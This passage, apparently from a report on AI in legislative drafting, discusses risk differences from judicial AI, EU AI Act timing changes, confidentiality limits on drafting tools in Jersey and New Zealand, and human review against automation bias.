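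There is a reasonable case for treating AI in judging and AI in legislative drafting differently. A judge's decision binds the people in the case, while a wrong suggestion about a bill has to get past a drafter and a vote before it affects anyone. But the Estonian error got through parliament, and a faulty law affects everyone it covers until someone corrects it. A bill checker that only flags problems carries less risk than a system like HUD's, which recommended deletions and drafted the official reasons for them.

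The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. It did not extend those duties to drafting tools outside the high-risk category. The duties include enabling human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, so an office that wants this protection for such a tool has to write its own rules.

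Confidentiality restricts which tools an office can use, because draft bills are often secret until a government introduces them. Jersey's drafters can't put live drafts into their public tool for mapping the logic of a provision. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office began its trials with published bills and preferred models hosted within the country. These precautions can rule out the most capable models, so accuracy figures for a leading commercial model may not apply to the smaller one an office runs on its own servers.

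Most official rules also require a person to review the output, as the British business department's policy does. *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), guidance for regulators from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, calls human review necessary but not sufficient because of automation bias. It advises organisations to regularly examine how their reviewers work with the AI as well as what the AI produces. A drafting office could do this by recording how often its lawyers reject the tool's flags and how often they find errors it missed. If both numbers fall towards zero, a reliance drill would help the office tell whether the tool has become very accurate or the lawyers have stopped checking.
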